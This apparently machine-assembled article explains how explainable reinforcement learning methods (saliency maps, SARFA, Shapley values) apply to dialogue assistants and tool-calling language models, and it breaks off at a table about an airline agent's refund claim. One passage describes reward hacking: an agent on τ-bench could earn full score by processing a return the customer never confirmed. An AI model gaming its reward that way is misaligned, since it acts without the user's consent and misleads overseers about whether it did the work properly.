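# Interpreting deep reinforcement learning policies in assistant systems

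## Assistants as reinforcement learning policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of choices that earn a high total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the choices. The method is best known from game-playing programs, but *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of training a dialogue system this way back to 1997. Developers now use it to train language models that look up orders and change flight reservations for users.

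Designers of such a network specify a reward, and training adjusts a large number of weights. The rule by which the network chooses its actions exists only as those weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. How well the field's methods suit an assistant depends on what the assistant observes, what counts as an action and what earns a reward.

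### Policies, returns and advantages

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the program receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number from a scoring rule. The situation then changes and the next step begins. The policy is the trained function that gives the probability π(a | o) of each possible action a given the observation o. Some policies put all the probability on one action, so the same observation always produces the same action. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions in one episode, which for an assistant is usually one conversation.

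The return is the total reward from a given step onward. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Amazon trained an assistant, described below, that earns +1 when a conversation ends in success, −1 when it ends in failure and nothing in between, with γ = 0.9. If success comes with the fifth action, the return from the first action is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it comes with the third, the return is 0.81. The discount alone therefore makes a short successful conversation worth more than a long one, even without a penalty for each turn.

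The value of a situation, V(s), is the expected return from there if the policy carries on as usual. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the policy first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. If the expected return is 0.5 at the current point and 0.6 after offering the user a single game, the offer has an advantage of 0.1. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) writes the advantage with the observed return in place of Q, which amounts to estimating it from one conversation. Many training algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable.

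### When the user's goal is hidden

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the policy observes the full state. Assistants rarely observe the full state, which makes the process partially observable. The part they can't observe is typically what the user wants.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to ask clarifying questions before a long web-research job begins. This is an unusually clear example of a policy acting on partial information. The hidden state is the user's complete intent, which stays fixed throughout the conversation. The observation is the dialogue so far, and the action is the next question. Each reply depends on the user's intent and so reveals a little of it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a report about deep research agents. The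 request could cover memory designs, base models or uses in finance, but this user is a product manager who cares only about closed-source commercial products.

In other set-ups, the agent sees less. In *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline can reach the company's database only through tool calls, and it cannot see the written instruction that tells a simulated customer what to want. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) points out that the customer may disclose this instruction bit by bit. A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), lets the customer act as well, for instance on a phone with a roaming problem, so the agent also has to work out the state of the customer's device.

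The policy receives a user's words but not the wishes behind them, which limits how its actions can be explained. For example, "It asked about scope because this user wanted only commercial products" cannot be right as it stands. A faithful explanation, meaning one that matches the process that produced the action, has to refer to the words or to whatever the network has inferred from them.

### Dialogue managers

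The older kind of assistant uses a pipeline, which Kwan and colleagues divide into four components. The first recognises the intent and details in the user's sentence. The second maintains the dialogue state, a running record of the conversation. The third is the policy, which picks the next move, and the fourth turns that move into a sentence. Reinforcement learning trains the policy, whose actions are dialogue acts. Each act combines a type, such as requesting or confirming, with the details it concerns. For example, "request the date" is one act, however the fourth component words it. The reward is usually a large positive number for a successful dialogue and a large negative one for a failure, with a small penalty per turn.

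In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) built such a manager for restaurant search and film booking, using neural networks throughout. One part tracks the user's goal by assigning a probability to each candidate value of each item, such as the date or the film. The policy network is small, with a single hidden layer. It takes in an encoding of the dialogue, those probabilities and a summary of the database results, and outputs a probability for every dialogue act. The policy therefore acts on an estimate of the user's goal, which may be wrong.

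Amazon put a policy of this kind in front of the public. Fazel-Zarandi, Biswas and colleagues, in *Towards Personalized Dialog Policies for Conversational Skill Discovery* (2019), describe an Alexa agent that helps people find a game among 1,903 voice apps, which Amazon calls skills. Its state has seven variables:

- the user's latest intent (17 possible values)
- the agent's previous action (8)
- the previous prompt (56)
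- the extra information that came with it, such as a star rating (5)
- the category the user has chosen (191)
- whether this is a first-time user (2)
- the number of turns so far (up to 110)

In theory, that makes about 1.6 billion combinations, most of which no conversation would reach. There are only eight actions, including offering one skill, offering three categories, launching a skill and ending the session. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, chooses among them, and a mask rules out impossible actions such as launching a skill before the user has picked one.

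The team ran a rule-based agent with real users, trained a user simulator on 180,000 of the resulting dialogues, trained the network against the simulator, and then compared the network with the rule-based agent in live use. With the learned policy, 76.99% of 32,295 users launched a skill, compared with 73.41% of 32,032 with the rule-based agent, and dialogues were shorter on average (4.65 against 4.97). The rate had been 46.42% with a simpler baseline that only recommended popular skills.

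That is solid evidence that the policy works, but much weaker evidence about how it works. The rules did better with returning users (74.49%) than with first-time users (72.68%), while the learned policy did about equally well with both (76.76% and 77.14%). Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy has adapted to user attributes. It may have, but a policy that ignored the first-time flag and was simply better overall could produce the same even result. Explanation methods are meant for distinguishing between possibilities like these, which success rates cannot do.

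The Alexa agent also shows how much of an assistant's behavior can lie outside its policy. The system randomly picks the exact prompt and the extra information from those that fit the action the policy chose, and the old rules handle requests for details. Examining the network therefore can't explain why the agent mentioned a star rating, because that information was picked at random.

### Language models that call tools

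In newer assistants, a language model reads the conversation as text and writes the next piece of it, with no separate record-keeping component and no short menu of actions. The model first learns to imitate text and is then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, or it may be verifiable, meaning that a program checks the result, for example by running unit tests on code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training with either kind of reward also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version.

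What counts as an action is less settled for assistants, and the choice changes what there is to explain. An action can be as small as one token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000. The state is then the prompt plus everything written so far, and the transition appends the new token. An action can also be as large as the whole answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes preference training this way, as a single-step decision process with one prompt, one response and one score. Neither description fits well when an assistant talks to a user over several rounds and calls tools in between. For such agents, *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) treats each complete turn as one action, and *Agent Lightning* (2025) similarly treats everything the model writes in one call as one action. In *Agent-R1* (2025), an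 action may be a reply, a structured tool call, or a mixture of reasoning and either.

The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, but explanations at the two levels are not related so simply. "Why did the assistant call the booking tool?" is a question about a turn. At the token level, the answer may lie in a sentence of reasoning written well before the tool's name, after which the call was close to certain. At the turn level, there is one choice to explain, but the alternatives are all the other texts the model might have written, and whoever explains the choice has to decide which of them to compare it with.

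Zhang and colleagues divide actions into text, which is meant to be read and does not change the outside world, and operations, which fetch information or change something. This distinction is doubtful for an assistant, because the user is part of the outside world. Yao and colleagues treat a message to the customer as an action with consequences. In their account, a tool call changes the database in a fixed way, while the customer's reply to a message can differ from one run to the next. A clarifying question can alter the course of a conversation as much as any tool call.

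In one *τ-bench* task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The airline's written rules forbid it, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. When the conversation ends, a program gives a reward of 1 if the database matches the one correct outcome and the agent gave the customer the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can score 1 while breaking a rule, for example by processing a return the customer never confirmed. They built the tasks for testing, but a policy trained on such a score could learn to skip the confirmation. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high measured reward in a way the designers did not intend.

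A single score at the end also gives little information about the turns that led to it. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains its tool-calling agent on the final reward alone, with no discounting. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, runs several attempts at the same task and computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1, including the tokens of a pointless search. Li and colleagues object that turns contribute unequally to the outcome, so they train a second network to estimate values, which gives each turn its own advantage. They tested this method on a simulated web shop and a box-pushing puzzle, with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. When someone is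 trying to explain a single action, the "advantage" in a training log may describe the whole conversation instead.

Much of this training also uses simulated users. *MUA-RL* (2025) has a language model play the user inside the training loop, while *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. At Amazon, the rule-based agent succeeded about 68% of the time in simulation but 73.41% of the time with real customers. Making the simulated user less forthcoming does not easily solve the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) limited how much of the user's reply reached a tool-using agent during training, and found that this served terse users no better than training with full replies. Any explanation method that re-runs a conversation with something changed needs a simulated user, and will inherit these faults.

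### A booking assistant small enough to check

Real policies are too large for anyone to know in advance what a correct explanation of them would be, so a small hypothetical policy is a helpful example. It controls a telephone assistant that books tables, and it receives two yes-or-no features, "date given" and "speech recogniser confident". If the caller has given a date, the assistant books with probability 0.9 when the recogniser is confident and 0.2 when it is not. If the caller has not given a date, it never books. Whenever it does not book, it asks a question.

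Those numbers are the entire policy, so we can check a method's account of the policy against them. Recogniser confidence adds 0.7 to the probability of booking if the caller has given a date and nothing otherwise, so no single figure for "the effect of confidence" is right in every situation. The policy observes only these two features. It does not observe the date the caller really wants, which the recogniser can get wrong even when its confidence is high.

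### Five things an explanation may target

People who ask for an explanation of this assistant may want different things. Rachum and colleagues distinguish the target of an explanation (the thing to explain) from its source (the information used to explain it), and combine three earlier surveys into a list of five targets. The questions below apply their list to the booking assistant.

| Target | Example question | Papers surveyed |
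|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it book at the fourth turn of this call? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which turns of this call led to the wrong booking? | 11 |
| Policy | How does it decide, in general, when to book? | 192 |
| Objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | How did training produce a policy that sometimes books on a doubtful date? | 17 |

Policy-level work outnumbers the other four combined. The small numbers for those four don't measure neglect, because the surveys sort papers differently. Only one of the three surveys has a category for trajectories, and only one has a category for objectives. The pooled list includes a technique that splits the expected reward into named parts as an example under "action", while *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) places it under the learning process. Saulières, who uses three targets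 (policy, sequence and action), says that the field has no agreed scheme.

The counts also reflect the classical field more than present-day assistants. Saulières collected papers only up to 2024, and much of the policy-level group consists of policies in a readable form, such as decision trees or short programs, or of readable copies of a neural network. The booking assistant's policy can be written in three sentences, but no one has a comparable version of a language model that calls tools. Milani and colleagues warn that an explanation based on a readable copy applies to the copy, which only approximates the original. Rachum and colleagues find that all five targets are a poor fit for habits that recur across many conversations, and propose scoring such habits directly with what they call behaviour measures.

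### Where methods built for classifiers run into trouble

Many techniques for explaining a single action come from work on classifiers, which are networks that assign an input, such as a photograph, one of several labels. Milani and colleagues explain that the state takes the place of the input and the action takes the place of the label. This mapping is convenient but leaves out most of what makes the problem sequential.

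An action's consequences come late, so the policy may ask a question now because the answer helps a booking go through six turns later. The policy's earlier actions also affect its later inputs, and Liu and colleagues warn that one small mistake can lead a dialogue manager into states it has never learned to handle. The policy can't observe the full state, so it can receive identical observations from two callers who want opposite things. Both the policy's choices and the user's replies are partly random, so the booking assistant will treat one doubtful date in five differently from the rest without any difference in the input to explain it. No step has a correct label, because the reward is typically based on the finished conversation and doesn't show what the policy should have done at, for example, the third turn.

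## Attributing an action to parts of the current input

Most of the methods that explainable reinforcement learning borrowed from classifiers try to identify which parts of the current observation led the policy to its action. They produce an attribution, a set of scores that divides responsibility for the action among the parts of the input. If the policy receives images, researchers usually draw the scores over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Much of the evidence about these maps comes from agents that play Atari video games. Such an agent receives a few recent screens and outputs a number, called a logit, for each possible move. Moves with larger logits are more probable.

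### Four kinds of saliency map

A gradient map shows how quickly the logits would change if each pixel changed slightly. The table of these rates is called the Jacobian, so the maps are also called Jacobian saliency maps. Computing them requires access to the network's weights. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes an early use by Wang and colleagues, who trained a network with two streams on a driving game. One stream estimated the value of the situation and the other estimated the advantage of each action. In the gradient maps, the advantage stream responded to cars just ahead and to nothing when the road was clear, which makes sense because the choice of action hardly matters then.

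A perturbation map needs only the network's outputs. Greydanus and colleagues (2017) blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and measure how much the logits move. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the altered screen is

o′ = o · (1 − M) + blur(o) · M

where M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 around it. The score of the pixel is

S(i, j) = ½ · ‖ℓ(o) − ℓ(o′)‖²

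where ℓ is the list of logits, and the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared differences over all actions. Repeating this across the screen produces the map. Putting the network's estimate of the expected return in place of the logits produces a second map, for the value.

To compute object saliency, Iyer and colleagues find each object on the screen by matching it to a template, paint over it with the background colour, and record the change in the action values. For networks that contain an attention layer, attention saliency maps display the layer's weights without altering the input. Each weight controls how much the later layers receive from one position in the input. A large weight means that information from that position passed through, but the action might have been the same without it.

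There is some good evidence that these maps can catch real faults. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent on screens with added "hint" pixels that showed an expert's most likely move. The agent played well, and its perturbation maps highlighted the hints. Because the researchers had planted this shortcut themselves, they could check that the maps were right. They also found that the maps of an agent that kept running into the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man showed little response to the ghosts.

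### SARFA and the chosen action

The perturbation score adds up the changes in every logit, whichever action the policy chose. This is awkward in chess, where removing one piece can alter the prospects of many moves that nobody asked about. Puri and colleagues (2020), who also tried their maps on chess players, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to deal with it. SARFA converts the action values into probabilities P with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^Q. It then removes a feature and computes

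Δp = P(o, â) − P(o′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

Here Δp measures specificity, the fall in the probability of the chosen action â, and K measures relevance. To compute K, SARFA excludes the chosen action and rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions to sum to 1. It then computes D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new proportions and the old, which is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the proportions stay the same, D is 0 and K is 1. The more the removal changes them, the closer K gets to 0. The final score S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low whenever either is low.

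A made-up assistant shows the difference. It can book, ask a question, or transfer the call to a person, and it chose to book. The table gives its probabilities for these actions when one feature at a time is removed. The perturbation score uses the logarithms of the probabilities as logits.

| Feature removed | Book | Ask | Transfer | Perturbation score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – |
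| Date | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| Party size | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Regular caller | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.47 | 0 |

Whether the caller is a regular doesn't affect the probability of booking, only the relative probabilities of the other actions. The perturbation score still ranks this feature above the date, while SARFA scores it zero. Removing the date lowers the probability of booking by the same amount as removing the party size, but SARFA scores the party size slightly lower because removing it also changes the relative probabilities of asking and transferring.

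That discount is unhelpful to someone who wants to know why the assistant booked *instead of asking*. They would care about the party size in particular, because removing it shifts most of the lost probability to asking. SARFA also gives no score to a feature that counted against the chosen action, because the harmonic mean only makes sense when Δp is positive. And with only two actions, as in the booking assistant of the previous section, K is always 1 because only one other action remains, so SARFA ranks features by Δp alone.

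### Testing what the maps seem to show

A saliency map is a set of scores that researchers have to interpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how they do this. From a pool of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents, made in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 claims equated the bright areas with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with any additional experiment.

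Those three experiments show that checking a claim can take little work. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet next to a familiar path, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned the triangular formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before. Rupprecht and colleagues thought that a submarine agent had not learned to surface for air, so they ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. By contrast, one paper reported that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues can't see what observation would count against that claim.

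They recommend stating each claim so that it can be proved wrong, by specifying which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims, using gradient, perturbation and object maps, on agents playing Breakout and Amidar in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game state directly instead of altering the screen image.

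In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel in a different place. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the left, but the original pattern still did not reappear. The tunnel's salience therefore depended on its location, which rules out a general response to tunnels. The agent could still be aiming at tunnels only where it usually digs them, a possibility the experiment couldn't test because it compared saliency maps and did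 not measure where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player tries to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. This may be because the agent uses the score to tell where it is on a familiar route, since the game always unfolds in the same way. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, averaging 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each. They reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the object saliency of the score display stayed close to its normal course throughout. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent therefore depended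 on the displayed score, as the saliency map had indicated, but the map looked much the same whether altering the score did a lot of harm or very little.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they get closer, so that the agent can dodge them. The maps seemed to show this when the researchers watched them, but across 1,000 frames the correlation between distance and object saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. It was almost zero when the researchers moved the enemies themselves (−0.06 to 0.04). In ordinary play, the perturbation maps showed a weak relationship in the expected direction for all five enemies (−0.19 to −0.32), which someone with only the recordings might have taken as confirmation. After the researchers moved the enemies, these correlations were small and of both signs.

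Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. Their three case studies show that the maps can mislead even when a claim looks obvious, and that an experiment on the game state can expose the error. The studies cover only two games and one type of network, so they can't establish how often this happens.

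### Shapley values for the booking assistant

Removing one feature at a time can also count the same effect twice. The booking assistant books with probability 0.9 when a date is given and the speech recogniser is confident. Without the date, the probability would fall by 0.9 to 0, and without the confidence, it would fall by 0.7 to 0.2. These two effects add up to 1.6, although there was only 0.9 to explain, because most of the 0.9 depends on having both features and is counted once for each. The method undercounts when two features carry the same information, because removing either one changes nothing and both get a score of zero.

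Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination. Start with nothing known, reveal the features one after another, and record how much each one changes the result when it is revealed. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, for n features,

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all sets C of the other features, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C), called the characteristic function, is the result when only the features in C are known. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division meets all of these fairness conditions: the shares add up to the difference between the result with all features known and the result with none known; two features that always make the same difference as each other get equal shares; a feature that never makes a difference gets no share; and the shares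 for a mixture of two games are the same mixture of the two games' shares.

v(C) is difficult to calculate because a policy network has no defined behaviour when some of its inputs are missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, proposed a solution called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). To find the probability of an action when only some features are known, SVERL averages the policy's probability of that action over all the situations the policy visits that match the known features, weighting each by how often it occurs.

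Suppose the booking assistant meets its four possible inputs equally often. Its average probability of booking is 0.275 across all four inputs (0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0), 0.55 across the two with a date (0.9 and 0.2), and 0.45 across the two where the recogniser is confident (0.9 and 0). The two features can be revealed in either order, and each feature's share is the average of what it adds in the two orders. The date adds 0.275 if it comes first (0.55 − 0.275) and 0.45 if it comes second (0.9 − 0.45), so its share is 0.3625. Confidence adds 0.175 if it comes first (0.45 − 0.275) and 0.35 if it comes second (0.9 − 0.55), so its share is 0.2625. The two shares sum to 0.625, which is the difference between 0.9 and the starting average of 0.275.

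Now suppose that the policy's weights stay the same, but callers who give a date also tend to speak clearly. The assistant encounters "yes, yes" 40% of the time, "no, no" 40%, and each of the mixed cases 10%.

| | Inputs equally frequent | Inputs correlated |
|---|---|---|
| P(book), nothing known | 0.275 | 0.38 |
| P(book), date known | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| P(book), confidence known | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| P(book), both known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
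| Share of the date | 0.3625 | 0.28 |
| Share of confidence | 0.2625 | 0.24 |

Both shares have shrunk because booking is now more common to begin with, which leaves less to explain. They are also closer together because each feature now carries much of the information the other would add. The same policy function, acting on the same input, gets a different explanation because it visits different situations. A team that compared the shares before and after a new group of callers arrived could easily and mistakenly conclude that the policy had changed.

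An alternative method treats the features as independent. It keeps the known features and fills in the others with values from a randomly chosen situation. In the correlated case this gives shares of 0.31 and 0.21. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), the popular SHAP software package, which earlier researchers applied to reinforcement learning, makes this assumption of independence. The advantage of random filling is that a feature the policy never uses always gets a share of exactly zero. With SVERL's averages, such a feature can get a share merely because it is correlated with one that the policy does use. But random filling creates combinations that never occur, and a network's output on an impossible input is hard to interpret. Beechey and colleagues prefer SVERL's averages for that reason.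 They add that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a feature that truly makes no difference is rare.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

So far the thing to divide has been the probability of an action. Someone might instead want to know which features help the assistant succeed, or which features make the expected return look high or low. SVERL has a separate characteristic function for each:

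- For *behaviour*, v(C) is the probability of the action when the policy knows only the features in C.
- For the *outcome*, v(C) is the expected return if the policy acts on the features in C whenever it is in the situation under study, and on full information everywhere else.
- For a *prediction*, v(C) is the best estimate of the return that someone could make from the features in C, while the policy itself goes on seeing everything.

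Beechey and colleagues illustrate these with a self-driving car that passes two road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows both arrows. It loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have been just as good, but turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map. The direction and the distance get equal shares throughout, because either is enough to tell the two signs apart.

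| Share of each feature | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn the car took) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign explains why the car turned right, but it doesn't contribute to the car's success, because both roads were equally good. It lowers the *estimated* return, since 10 miles on the sign means the car is still far away. Someone who read the prediction shares as explaining the car's choice would think the sign counted against turning right.

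Beechey and colleagues (2023) note that several earlier studies made this kind of mistake by running SHAP on the value function to explain an agent. They use noughts and crosses to show the problem. When both the agent and its opponent play perfectly, every game is a draw, so the value of every position is zero. Shapley values for the value function are then zero for every square, even in a position where the agent has to block the opponent's row or lose. In that position, the outcome shares are highest for the opponent's two marks, which a human player would also point to.

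Suppose that the assistant in the booking example has only two possible actions, that the expected return is 0.8 after booking and 0.6 after asking another question, and that the call does not come back to the same situation. Each outcome share is then the behaviour share times the advantage of booking over asking, which is 0.2. With equally frequent inputs, the date gets 0.0725 and confidence 0.0525. If booking and asking were equally good, both outcome shares would be zero. If booking were worse, both would be negative, showing that the two features make the policy more likely to choose the worse action. The behaviour shares would stay the same whichever action was better.

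These results still need interpretation. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the policy's internal reasoning. In 2023 they explained at some length why one coordinate of a simulated taxi contributed less than the other. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values, so they had given a plausible explanation for the wrong numbers. In a later example, on the puzzle game Minesweeper, they tested their interpretation. Some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome shares, which suggested that observing those squares made the agent more likely to open them. They calculated the shares for the probability of opening each square, and the result supported this interpretation.

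Averaging behaviour shares over many situations, such as a month of calls, does not show which slot matters most. Beechey and colleagues prove that for SVERL this average is zero for every feature and every policy, because the shares measure departures from the policy's usual behaviour, and those departures cancel out over everything the policy does. The same holds for prediction shares. A useful summary has to use something else, such as a selected group of situations.

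### Making Shapley values affordable

With n features there are 2^n combinations, and each one requires an average over the situations that the policy visits. The Alexa game-finding assistant has only seven state variables, which give 128 combinations, but about 1.6 billion possible states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to approximate the results of these calculations.

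The first network learns the characteristic function for behaviour. It trains on situations from the policy's experience in which a random selection of features has been replaced by a value that never occurs in real data, and it predicts the probability the policy gave to an action. Many situations look identical once some features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their probabilities, which is what SVERL requires. For outcomes, another network learns the expected return when the policy acts on partial information in one situation. A last network outputs the shares of all the features at once. It is trained so that, for a random set C, the shares of the features in C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the result with no features known. The method then divides any remaining difference from the total equally among the features.

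The booking example with equally frequent inputs is small enough to do this by hand. The best fit for the date alone is 0.55 − 0.275 = 0.275, and for confidence alone it is 0.45 − 0.275 = 0.175. These add up to 0.45, which is 0.175 short of the required 0.625. Adding half of the shortfall to each gives the exact Shapley values, 0.3625 for the date and 0.2625 for confidence.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could also compute the true values. For outcome explanations, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. Networks that relied on an earlier network's estimates did worse than those that received exact values, so errors build up along the chain. Whether this is accurate enough depends on the use. For shares of a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 would mean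 a typical error of 0.1, enough to reverse the order of 0.28 and 0.24.

Beechey and Şimşek also ran versions of the game with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates with 36 features as with 24. In a separate test on simple grids, the amount of training needed depended much more on the number of states than on the number of features. Nobody can compute the true shares in the large games, so a low training error there shows only that the last network agrees with the first network's estimates, as they acknowledge. A variant that drops the first network and replaces each average with a single randomly drawn situation halved the total training time in the small game and was more accurate.

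Two further experiments on the small game are relevant to assistants whose policies keep changing. A company's logs often come from older versions of its policy. In the first experiment, giving more weight to the logged choices that the current policy would also make reduced the error, but fresh data from the current policy gave a lower error. The second experiment trained the explanation networks alongside the policy. With one or two explanation updates for each policy update, the error rose sharply whenever the policy improved quickly, but with ten or fifty it stayed fairly low.

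### From pixels to slots and text

The experiments above used games, grids and puzzles, so the points below about assistants are inferred from how the methods work. A dialogue manager is in one respect easier to explain than an Atari agent. Its inputs often have names, such as "date given" or "number of turns", so nobody has to guess whether a bright patch stands for a tunnel. A manager like the one Liu and colleagues built has only part of this advantage, because some of its input is a learned encoding of the conversation, a list of numbers without individual meanings.

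Gradients are poorly suited to named slots because a slot is either filled or empty, while a gradient describes the effect of making it very slightly less filled. Two networks could give the same outputs for all four inputs of the booking assistant and still have very different gradients between those inputs, where no real input lies. Text has the same problem. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers and can compute a gradient for them, but a small change to the numbers for "Friday" does not produce another word.

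Perturbation can produce unrealistic inputs. Atrey and colleagues point out that the game could never have produced a blurred or masked screen, so the network's response to one may not be meaningful. Changing slots can cause the same problem. Setting the Alexa assistant's turn count to the first turn while leaving "previous action: offered three categories" in place creates a conversation that could not exist. Deleting a candidate date from a tracker that assigns probabilities to dates leaves probabilities that no longer add up to 1. A special "unknown" value doesn't solve the problem by itself because, as Beechey and colleagues observe, a policy may not treat such a value as missing information unless it was trained to. FastSVERL can use one because it trains a separate network to handle it.

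Masking text can also change its meaning. Deleting "don't" from "don't book the early table" leaves a fluent request for the opposite, so the change in the policy's action measures its response to a different instruction rather than to a missing word. Masking can also understate the importance of repeated information. "Friday the 9th" gives the date twice, so deleting either half may change nothing. Atrey and colleagues sort alterations into three kinds, each with a counterpart in conversation. A *distortion* changes the surface but not the underlying situation, as a misspelling does. A *semantics-preserving* change alters the situation while keeping the concept under study, as when the user asks for the same date at a different restaurant. A *fat-hand* change alters more than the experimenter meant to. For instance, moving a booking from Friday to Monday may also move it to a day when the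 restaurant is closed.

Shapley values are also hard to compute for text. A 50-word message has 2^50 possible subsets of words, about a million billion. Beechey and colleagues suggest treating groups of features as single units, which for an assistant could be slots, sentences or whole earlier steps of a conversation. SVERL's averages are a bigger obstacle, because they require many visited situations that share the known features, and long conversations almost never repeat word for word. Another model would have to generate plausible replacements for the hidden text, and the explanation would then depend on that model's predictions of what users say.

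Earlier messages in a conversation also affect later ones, so editing one can make the transcript contradict itself. If a researcher changes the date in the user's first message, for example, the assistant's second message may still repeat the original date. Atrey and colleagues expect their approach to work poorly when researchers intervene repeatedly on agents with memory. Gajcin and Dusparic object more generally that a saliency map explains an action by the current state alone and leaves out goals, plans and earlier events. In their example, an agent walks towards a blue lock because it picked up a blue key some time ago. When a language model's input includes the whole transcript, an attribution method can at least identify the earlier message that influenced an action. For a dialogue manager, this is possible only if its summary of the conversation has kept the relevant fact.

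When the input has few features and the question is narrow, a direct test may work better than any of these scores. For example, the success rates did not show whether the learned Alexa policy uses its first-time flag. SVERL's behaviour shares could not show this either, because the flag might get a share simply by being correlated with something else, such as the category a user picks. An engineer could instead take recorded states, flip only the flag, and compare the values of the eight actions before and after. The flipped states would be realistic, because a first-time user and a returning user can have exactly the same conversation. If the values never changed, the policy would be ignoring the flag.

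## Tracing an action back through earlier turns and tool calls

An airline's customer-service agent, a language model that calls tools, tells a customer who has just cancelled a trip that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An auditor wants to know where this claim came from. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, use the conversation as their main example. These are the turns that matter:

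| Turn | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Customer | User ID |
| 9 | Tool | Lookup result with an insurance field |
| 23 | Customer | Health reason for cancelling |
| 24 | Agent | Judgement that the customer is eligible |
| 27 | Tool | Confirmation of the cancellation |
| 28 | Agent | Claim about the full refund |

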